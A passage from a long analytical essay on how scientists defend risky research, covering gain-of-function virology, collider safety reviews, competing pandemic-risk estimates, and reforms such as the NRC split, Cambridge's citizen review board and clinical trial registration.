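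But none of these examples involved making a possible pandemic virus more dangerous. They belong to gain-of-function research in the broad sense, while the dispute is about a small group of experiments within it. A field can gain a lot by switching between the two meanings. Its members include insulin when they count benefits but, when they count risks, define the term so narrowly that hardly any experiment qualifies, as in Stanley Perlman's strict definition. Virologists have a fair reason to defend the broad category, because legislators have sometimes threatened all of it. Even so, the success of insulin is of very little help in deciding whether to alter H5N1. Imperiale told Undark that there have been "very, very few" experiments of the dangerous kind, so neither side has much of a record to cite.

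### A "small but vocal group"

In February 2023 more than 100 virologists, including Goodrum and Lowen, published *Virology under the Microscope*, a joint defence of their field. They wrote that a "small but vocal group" had mixed up legitimate questions about laboratory safety with uncertainty about the origin of Covid-19. They thought this had confused the public and, in many instances, led to "ill-informed condemnation of virology". They described themselves as "a broad group of working virologists" who wanted to help policymakers, and explained how gain-of-function methods work and how the US government oversees them.

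The virologists' complaint has merit. The safety of a proposed experiment depends on the experiment, not on how the pandemic began, and even if a laboratory in Wuhan started it, that would not make every virologist reckless. Some politicians did treat the pandemic's origin and the safety of new experiments as one issue, and virologists had reason to fear laws that would restrict harmless research. Felicia Goodrum told Undark that colleagues who study coronaviruses or influenza had stopped work for up to six months while they waited for a risk review, which is a serious problem for a doctoral student.

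However, the complaint does not fit the critics with the longest records. Lipsitch and Osterholm had objected to particular experiments years before Covid-19. The group calling for more oversight was not obviously small either, since the government's biosecurity board had proposed wider controls a month before the article appeared. The two questions also partly overlap. Ralph Baric, who had collaborated with the Wuhan institute's Shi Zhengli, told Congress in 2024 that it was irresponsible of her to handle coronaviruses at a lower containment level than his laboratory used. He said this was one of the main reasons he did not want people to dismiss a possible laboratory escape.

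The phrase "small but vocal" describes the critics' number and volume without addressing whether they are right. It is a familiar kind of boundary-work, separating responsible experts from noisy outsiders. Lipsitch responded in kind, telling Undark that advocates of looser rules are themselves very vocal, publish nearly the same article over and over, and in effect tell the public to "stay out". This is unfair to Goodrum and colleagues, who called for balanced public discussion and offered their advice to policymakers. He has better grounds for complaining that some virologists have called him and other scientists unqualified. An epidemiologist may know less than a virologist about how a virus enters a cell, but probably knows more about how an outbreak spreads.

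Most of the signatories disclosed NIH funding, although they said that no funding supported the article. Sutton, whose H7N9 proposal NIH had refused, was one of them. The people best placed to describe the benefits of the research therefore mostly had laboratories that depended on its main American funder, though this does not discredit what they wrote.

### Who does the sums, and who bears the risk

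A comparison of risk and benefit sounds neutral. In its simplest form, a reviewer approves an experiment if

*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the chance that the work causes an outbreak, and *H* is the harm the outbreak would do. The result can favour the work even when everyone involved is honest.

*B* is often overstated because it includes benefits that safer research could have produced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risky programme would save 1,000 lives on average and kill 200 people through accidents. Judged alone, it easily passes a cost-benefit test. But if spending the same money on safe research would save 900 lives, the risky programme would save only 100 more while causing 200 expected deaths, so it fails. Applicants have little reason to make this comparison when they can cite the full 1,000.

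Uncertainty is another problem for the comparison. If *B* includes knowledge of unknown and possibly enormous value, a reviewer can always imagine a benefit big enough to outweigh the danger. Estimates of *p* are uncertain too, and Fouchier rejected Lipsitch's outright. A reviewer who gives full weight to unquantified benefits and none to uncertain risks will approve nearly everything. Critics can make the opposite mistake by multiplying a guessed probability by a worst-case death toll and giving knowledge no value.

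NIH tried to deal with part of this during the funding pause by hiring an outside firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Lipsitch and Galvani had asked for an impartial, quantitative assessment in 2014, and the firm's 2016 report was at least written by people outside the field. But NIH paid for the report, as it paid for much of the research. If Atlas is right that nobody can quantify the benefits, the firm could not have given a reliable figure for them. Evidence on the risks was thin too. Two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), were still calling for basic research on how to reduce laboratory accidents in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*.

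Even perfect estimates would leave out the question of consent. Nicholas Evans, Lipsitch and Meira Levinson pointed out in 2015 that traditional laboratory safety protects the people who work there, whereas an escaped pandemic virus could harm anyone. The New Atlantis describes their comparison with medical trials, in which volunteers must agree to the risk. A doctor cannot enrol patients without their knowledge on the grounds that the trial will save more people than it harms. A simple comparison of risk and benefit allows much the same thing, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them.

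The public would also benefit if the research prevented a pandemic, and a laboratory cannot ask eight billion people for consent. But the scientists who propose an experiment can decide for themselves whether the knowledge is worth the danger, and they receive grants and publications whether or not the work ever protects anyone. Everyone else appears in the calculation only as part of *H*. Lipsitch and Galvani therefore wanted the assessment to be part of a wider international discussion that the people who perform or fund the research would not dominate.

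## How can a sound rebuttal be told from self-protection?

Estimates of an experiment's danger usually come from people who want the experiment to go ahead. Sometimes they are right that it is safe. Biologists have combined DNA from different species for half a century without causing the epidemic that some of them feared in 1974. Physicists have run two particle colliders that critics thought might destroy the Earth. These cases can help an outsider judge the next assurance of safety, though how the scientists argued is a more useful guide than the outcomes.

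### What a good outcome shows

*The Future of Biotech Governance* (ICGEB, 2025), a biotechnology organisation's statement for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, credits the conference with standards that let geneticists push their research to its limits "without endangering public health". *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates several questions that such praise treats as one: whether the predictions of danger were correct, whether they were reasonable given what people knew, whether the precautions helped, and whether they would have helped if the danger had been real.

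The good safety record of recombinant DNA research is mostly evidence that the sceptics were right about the danger, rather than that they had good reasons for their view. Scientists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the artificial combinations were less novel than they had seemed. Nobody at Asilomar knew this, so a biologist who dismissed the danger in 1975 was right but lacked one of the best reasons for thinking so. Some sceptics did offer reasons that colleagues could examine at the time. Bernard Davis, for example, argued that natural selection would work against the new organisms.

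If something has never happened in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*. (If the chance is *p*, a clean record has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.) Fifty years without an epidemic therefore only puts the yearly risk below about 6 per cent. Counting each laboratory separately gives a much lower limit. If 1,000 laboratories had worked throughout those years, it would be 3 in 50,000 per laboratory each year. This is good evidence that ordinary gene cloning is safe, especially since most of it took place under loosened rules, but it is weak evidence about experiments unlike those already done.

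The colliders' record is weaker evidence still, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

### The case for the colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it would create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them but drew attention to another possibility, the *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, and might eventually convert the whole planet. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but people asked more and more questions.

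Wilczek then joined three other physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, in reviewing the danger for Brookhaven. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that four conditions would all have to hold for a disaster to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, the collider would have to be able to make them, and their stable form would have to be negatively charged. Experts considered each condition unlikely.

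The reviewers also used the *cosmic-ray argument*, which is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Fast nuclei from space have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has survived. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

The comparison is imperfect because two beams that meet head-on can leave something almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, whatever it creates flies onward at high speed and may break up. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to happen often.

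CERN later faced the same question about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on Earth equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. They too had to account for the fact that black holes made by cosmic rays would move faster than those made by the LHC, so they pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would not have survived as long as they have.

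Four of the 2008 review's five authors worked in CERN's Theory Division. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a legal scholar's study of how courts should handle such cases, also objects that the reasons given for the collider's safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. A 2003 CERN report replied that any black hole would evaporate, but the next year a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned it. CERN then commissioned the work on dense stars. John Ellis, the 2008 review's lead author, later called the conclusion of such reviews "foregone", though he added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its safety arguments.

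Johnson thinks this history may show that the physicists started from the answer they wanted. It may also show ordinary scientific progress, since researchers should replace an argument when someone finds a flaw in it. The last version of the argument was the strongest, because it worked even if black holes did not evaporate. But the physicists had expressed full confidence in every version, including the ones they later abandoned, so their confidence was a poor guide to the quality of the argument.

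### How small a risk is small enough?

The CERN group's calculation implied that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, a limit the group called "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003), a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, multiplied this limit by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 people. If societies dislike risk, as is usually assumed, a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad.

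Kent also compared the limit with British policy on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an event that would typically kill about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard would require a yearly risk well below 10⁻¹⁵.

The 1 in 50 million was an upper limit on the risk, and it doesn't mean that RHIC was likely to kill 120 people. Kent accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct, but he objected that physicists had presented the limit as reassuring by itself. He argued that a limit used this way has to be acceptable even if the true risk is that high.

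Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The American reviewers responded better. Their first version had said that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, declined to say what risk was acceptable, and based their case on the physics. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response. But he understood that the government had approved the collider partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

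Kent's standard has problems too. It leaves out the benefits of research, as he partly conceded, and could forbid a great deal if regulators applied it everywhere. Some physicists suggested accepting any artificial risk smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die naturally. He was right on that narrow point, and the reviewers effectively conceded it in their revision. Their remaining defence was that theory ruled the disaster out, and the strength of that defence depends on how likely the theory, or their use of it, was to be wrong.

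### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to think about this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and its total probability is their sum:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster (X) given that the report's argument is sound (A). This estimate cannot fully account for mistakes in the report.

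Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks disaster very unlikely, and puts that at one in a thousand as well. The total is then

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

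A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physics may do better, but experts in the hard sciences also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. RHIC's safety case was also flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence without accounting for the fact that only survivors can observe anything. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when RHIC had been running for five years. The risk was still very low after their correction, at less than 10⁻¹² a year.

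The formula also has a weakness, because nobody knows P(X | not A). In the example above, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the total to about two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as RHIC's apparently did. The formula therefore shows only that a tiny figure needs support from outside the argument that produced it, not that the risk is high.

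A rebuttal can gain support from a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Ord and colleagues praised the research behind the LHC review for offering several arguments, each of which would matter only if the ones before it failed. They still thought the review should not be the final word.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. One reply is that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

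### One laboratory, two estimates

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, December 2014) used the formula to estimate the risk from virology experiments like the bird flu studies. It divided the four accidental infections reported by US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, by 2,044 laboratory-years of work on dangerous pathogens. It then multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start a wide outbreak, estimated from models at 5 to 60 per cent. This gave a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did the work.

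A month later, Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American data and concluded that his laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once every 33 billion years. The table converts both estimates to one laboratory-year, based on the ten people who had access to his facility.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
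|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 4 in 2,044, or 0.2% | Under 1 *viral* infection in 70,000 person-years, or 0.014% for ten people | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Assumed factor | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | 65% effective | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5 times |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | Same starting range | None |
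| Treated staff give off less virus | No adjustment | Assumed factor | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | About 100 contacts cut to one or none | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Assumed factor | 2 times |
| **Chance of an outbreak per year** | **0.01–0.1%** | **Under 1 in 33 billion** | **About 40 million times** |

Three round numbers, a 10 and two 100s, together contribute a factor of 100,000 to Fouchier's estimate. He acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how well each safety measure worked, and called his figures conservative.

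Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every row. They pointed out that the lack of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of data does not show that the rate is close to zero. By the 3/*n* rule, it is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15 per cent, not far below their own estimate of 0.2 per cent. They argued that Fouchier was partly counting the protection from vaccines and drugs twice, because many workers in the original data already had them. They also thought treatment would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

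Correcting that last factor alone would raise Fouchier's estimate only 12 to 20 times, so it would still be tiny. Their more damaging criticism was about how accidents happen. In CDC's anthrax and bird flu accidents of 2014, and a later one involving Ebola, staff had sent material out of a secure laboratory, wrongly believing it was harmless or uncontaminated. Vaccines, cabinets and quarantine in the first laboratory do little to protect people in the next one. Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if they would fail separately, but a single mislabelled tube could bypass most of them.

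Lipsitch and Inglesby suggested applying the correction from *Probing the Improbable*. If there is a 1 per cent chance that Fouchier's model is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is their own lowest figure, 0.01 per cent, then the overall risk is about one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times his estimate.

Fouchier did have a fair point that a laboratory with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff is probably safer than average. His critics agreed that a risk assessment should take some account of this. He also noted that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, which is encouraging but weak evidence. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories doing this kind of bird flu research in 2017. Even if all 14 had worked for ten years at the critics' infection rate, only 0.3 infections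 would be expected.

Gryphon Scientific, the firm NIH hired during the funding pause, later produced a third estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. That probably implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated. But even if ten American laboratories did this work, Gryphon's lowest estimate would be more than 60,000 times the risk that Fouchier's figure implies for all ten. The critics may have overstated the risk at a careful laboratory, but Fouchier's number is not credible.

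### Questions to ask of a rebuttal

A reader who cannot check the physics or the virology can still check whether a reply addresses the harm that critics described. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up", because almost anything has some probability under quantum mechanics. As Johnson explains, the joke was beside the point because the critics had a specific mechanism in mind. The argument from dense stars did address that mechanism. The Falmouth agreement on K12 addressed only one of the harms scientists had raised.

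Readers can also ask what finding would change the defenders' minds. Evidence that dense stars died too young would have undermined CERN's case. The laboratory's public statements were less open to correction. Its chief science officer told the *New Yorker* that officials were instructed to say the probability of disaster was zero, rather than very small. William Hamilton's rebuttal of phrenology passes this test easily, because his measurements could have confirmed the phrenologists' claim.

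Agreement among disinterested experts is valuable but can be hard to find. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and many of the rest know them. People in neighbouring fields can check parts of the argument, as an astronomer could check claims about dense stars. Johnson suggests that judges also consider the length of the chain of reasoning, since each step leaves room for bias. Ord and colleagues and Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, both recommend appointing one team to argue for safety and another to look for flaws.

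None of these checks works well unless the inputs are public. Fouchier deserves credit for printing every factor in his estimate, which let his critics dispute it in detail. We can check his critics' own paper in the same way. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, but their lowest inputs (24 per cent of seven billion people infected, 1 per cent of them dying) give about 17 million. The "2" was probably meant to be "20", since their final estimate of expected deaths fits the larger number.

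Critics and defenders should also have to meet the same standard. Fouchier once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but in 2015 he argued that it was adapted to ferrets and unlikely to spread well between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that, if so, the experiment was also a worse guide to human pandemics, and its benefits should shrink along with its risks. A critic who says that nobody has ruled out a disaster should likewise be able to describe how it could happen. If the defenders then rule out that mechanism with evidence others can check, they have answered the objection, even if they had a laboratory to protect.

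## Which countermeasures have worked in science and industry?

Spotting a weak rebuttal achieves little unless somebody has the power to act on it. Governments, cities, medical journals and trade associations have tried to give someone that power. Some of their measures changed what researchers and companies did, but there is good evidence of this for only a few.

### Separating promotion from regulation

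In 1954 the U.S. Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and the agency did both for twenty years. Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom* that it spent most of its money and attention on promotion and on nuclear weapons. (Walker was a historian at the agency that later took over reactor safety, but he had full access to the records and drew his own conclusions.) The AEC answered to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of senators and representatives whose advice on nuclear matters Congress usually followed. By 1970 the committee had become increasingly uncritical in defending the agency.

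From 1968 the AEC's regulatory staff tried to tighten the limits on radioactive releases from power plants. Other divisions of the agency opposed them, and the commissioners were reluctant. As public criticism grew, the commissioners came around, and early in 1970 they voted for lower limits. Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee then warned them that the change would undercut him so badly that he would stop supporting the AEC in Congress. The commissioners dropped the new limits and instead told plants to keep releases "as low as practicable". Operating plants were already well within the old limits.

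During the same months, the AEC was arguing with John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists it paid at the Livermore laboratory in California. The AEC had set up a programme there in 1963 to study the health effects of fallout. In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a physicist in Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed 375,000 American infants. Tamplin wrote a rebuttal arguing that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect at least a hundredfold, but Tamplin's own estimate allowed for up to 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths.

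John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology and medicine division, liked Tamplin's rebuttal of Sternglass but not Tamplin's own estimate. He suggested that Tamplin publish the rebuttal in a popular magazine and send the estimate separately to a technical journal. Totter had scientific reasons, including experiments on mice and dogs that seemed to contradict the estimate. But his plan would have given the general public only the reassuring half of the argument. Tamplin refused and published both halves together, and the AEC did not try to stop him.

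Gofman and Tamplin then turned to nuclear power. They calculated that if everyone in the United States received the permitted dose of 0.17 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), about 17,000 more people would develop cancer annually. They asked for a limit at least ten times lower. The AEC's scientists had good objections. Gofman and Tamplin had no new data and had extrapolated from much higher doses. The limit also applied at the boundary of a plant, so the population as a whole could not receive anything close to it, and Gofman and Tamplin agreed that actual exposure was far below it.

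Gofman and Tamplin's request was not extreme, however. The AEC's regulatory staff wanted an even larger cut, though the pair's critics at the agency apparently did not know that. An official reply to Senator Edmund Muskie, enclosed with a letter from US Surgeon General Steinfeld, described Gofman and Tamplin's approach as similar in principle to that of expert advisory groups.

How the AEC treated Gofman and Tamplin is still disputed. The commissioners considered requiring laboratory staff to clear popular articles with the agency, but decided to leave criticism to the scientists' peers. A senior manager at Livermore still pressed Tamplin to change a paper. When the two men's supporters alleged reprisals, the AEC sent two of its own officials to investigate, and they found no evidence. Muskie rejected their report as biased and asked a scientific society to investigate, according to the minutes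 of the AEC's Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine (1970). In an oral history published by ORAU, a university consortium, Gofman later recalled being ostracised and sanctioned. The internal inquiry may have been honest, but because the AEC was judging its own conduct towards its critics, a finding in its favour was unlikely to persuade people who already distrusted it.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversaw safety, while a separate agency took over weapons and energy research. Safety staff no longer shared commissioners with colleagues whose job was to promote reactors.

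It is harder to show that the split made regulation stricter, because there is no comparison group and some of the tightening began earlier. Walker credits the radiation dispute with helping to push the AEC towards stricter standards while it still had both jobs. In *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy and Its Impact*, Calabrese links Gofman's 1970 Senate testimony to the creation of BEIR I, a National Academy of Sciences review of radiation risks. Public criticism therefore had some effect without any reorganisation.

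The split did not end accusations of capture either. In 1987 a House subcommittee published a report accusing the NRC of "coziness" with the industry, and in 2007 Barack Obama, then running for president, called the agency a captive of the companies it regulated. These politicians' charges fall well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but they are plausible, because separating the two jobs removed only one source of pressure. The NRC still needed technical information from the operators. And in 1970 the final obstacle to lower limits had been Congress's Joint Committee, which a reorganisation of the agency would not have affected. Congress disbanded that committee in 1977.

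### Giving the decision to citizens

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a more radical change, taking a decision about research away from both the scientists and their funding agency. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the university had announced a public meeting in a small newspaper notice that did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover.

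The article reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years. Vellucci saw the laboratory as a question of public health. This allowed the city to use a legal power that neither Asilomar nor NIH had considered, since Massachusetts towns could forbid activities that might make residents ill. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

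The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board, and he chose residents as its members. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that if he included supporters and opponents of the research, they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. If he chose biologists, he would struggle to find any "who did not have preconceived views on the subject".

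Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the review board's members, who included the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who later became chairman. The review board was not entirely free of prior views, since Sheldon Krimsky, who studied social and environmental policy at Tufts University, was sympathetic to Science for the People, the group that had opposed Asilomar's approach.

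According to Cambridge Day, the members met twice a week for four months and ran their meetings like a jury trial, hearing both sides. They could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and internal safety reports. Scheffler writes that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", a standard that hardly any activity could have met if they had applied it literally.

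In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with extra precautions. It treated the philosophical questions about genetic engineering as outside its task, much as Baltimore had done at Asilomar, but insisted that scientists should not weigh the risks and benefits among themselves. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reported praise from leading scientists on both sides. George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, had one reservation. He thought that by asking P3 laboratories to use specially weakened bacteria, the board had made the rules strict enough for P4 experiments.

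Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead. It failed, and he then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's rules, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. It had these main provisions:

- Laboratories had to train all their staff, write a safety manual, test organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to check whether the bacteria survived in workers' intestines.
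- Each institution's own safety committee had to include a technician and a community member approved by the city.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories.
- The most hazardous class of experiments was forbidden.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

Time's *Doomsday* called these standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, but Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that they prohibited work NIH allowed. The standards also covered harm to laboratory staff, a danger that the experts at Falmouth set aside later that year. The residents may have been less expert, but they had no reason to define the hazard narrowly.

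Enforcement soon weakened. By 1979 the city's committee had lost so many members that it could not legally operate. The council had also accidentally repealed the rules in 1978. The mistake came to light only when Biogen, a new biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory in 1980.

Biogen then helped the city restore and revise the rules. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers thought Cambridge had already been through its dispute over DNA, while neighbouring towns might be about to start one. They were right about the neighbours. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents protested and the city seemed ready to consider a ban. It opened in Boston after another dispute and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024 the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and ninety of its communities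 had their own rules.

The case is good evidence that lay people can understand a technical dispute and reach a decision that both sides respect. It is also evidence against the prediction that local rules would drive research away, although the nearby universities would have attracted companies anyway. There is no evidence that the ordinance prevented any illness, and such evidence would be hard to find because the research turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

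Scheffler's later history also shows that a city can gain a stake in the work it regulates. By the early 1980s Cambridge needed jobs and tax revenue. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled Vellucci telling him privately that he would "roast" the company in public but wanted it in the city. The rules still gave officials some power over companies. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to answer the city's questions and help sample sewer water.

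### Committing to a test in advance

A board of citizens can question experts closely, but it depends on the results those experts choose to show it. Medical researchers could make weak results look strong by choosing a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking statistically significant by luck, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will, and the researchers can then report that one as the main outcome.

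*Registration* is meant to prevent this. Before the results are in, researchers enter their main outcome in a public database, so readers can compare the plan with the published paper. In the United States, pressure to register came from a 1997 law that created the database ClinicalTrials.gov, from leading journals, which began to refuse unregistered trials, and from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a part of NIH, which adopted the practice early for the trials it funded.

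In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared the results of large NHLBI trials published before and after 2000. They included every trial of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease that was funded between 1970 and 2012 and met their criteria. All 55 trials were randomized, and each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published later.

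None of the earlier trials had registered in advance, and all the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin call this a natural experiment, but nobody assigned registration at random, and a lot else in medicine changed around 2000. They considered several rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | Evidence in Kaplan and Irvin | How plausible it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Later trials compared drugs with effective treatments, so benefits were harder to find | 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo | Unlikely |
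| Companies had less influence on later trials | Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials | Unlikely |
| Researchers hid more failures before 2000 | Trials this large nearly always reach publication | Could explain a small part |
| Few promising drugs were left to test | Regulators had already approved all the treatments for some use | Possible, since approval for one use does not guarantee benefit in another |
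| Ordinary heart care improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add | Patients' outcomes kept improving | Possible, as Kaplan and Irvin accept |
| NHLBI took more control of design | It was directly involved in nearly 80% of later trials; researchers initiated most earlier ones | Possible |

A change in what the trials measured may explain some of the fall, but not most of it. Many of the early trials used measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can improve without saving lives. But the fall also appears among trials whose main outcome was death or a medical event such as a heart attack or stroke. On a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, about 7 of 14 such trials reported a benefit before 2000, and only 1 of 21 did afterwards.

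The strongest sign that registration mattered comes from the later trials themselves. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their declared main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, close to half of these trials might have reported success, not far below the earlier rate.

Even so, the registered trials in this sample are all more recent than the unregistered ones, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from that of date. A better comparison would use registered and unregistered trials from the same period. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* does this with a broader sample, and finds favourable results in 89 per cent of unregistered trials (31 of 35) and 64 per cent of registered ones (251 of 390).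 This gap is in the same direction as Kaplan and Irvin's but much smaller. It may also exaggerate the effect of registration, because researchers who ignore the policy may run trials that are weaker in other ways.

Null results can also become more common after registration is routine. In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, the share of fertility trials without a significant main result rose from 3 of 5 in 2010–2015 to 9 of 12 in 2021–2025, while trials grew much larger. These numbers are tiny, but they illustrate that trends in medical results have several causes.

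Registration probably accounts for an important part of the fall from 57 to 8 per cent, but nobody can say how much, and Kaplan and Irvin decline to call it the cause. Registration has a practical advantage over the other reforms because outsiders can check compliance without judging anyone's motives. But someone still has to enforce it. In the comparison of registered and unregistered trials, 96 of the 417 trials that could be classified were never registered or were registered only after researchers had started to measure the main outcome.

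### Industry codes, with and without an enforcer

Companies can also make promises in advance, though vague promises are easier to keep. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

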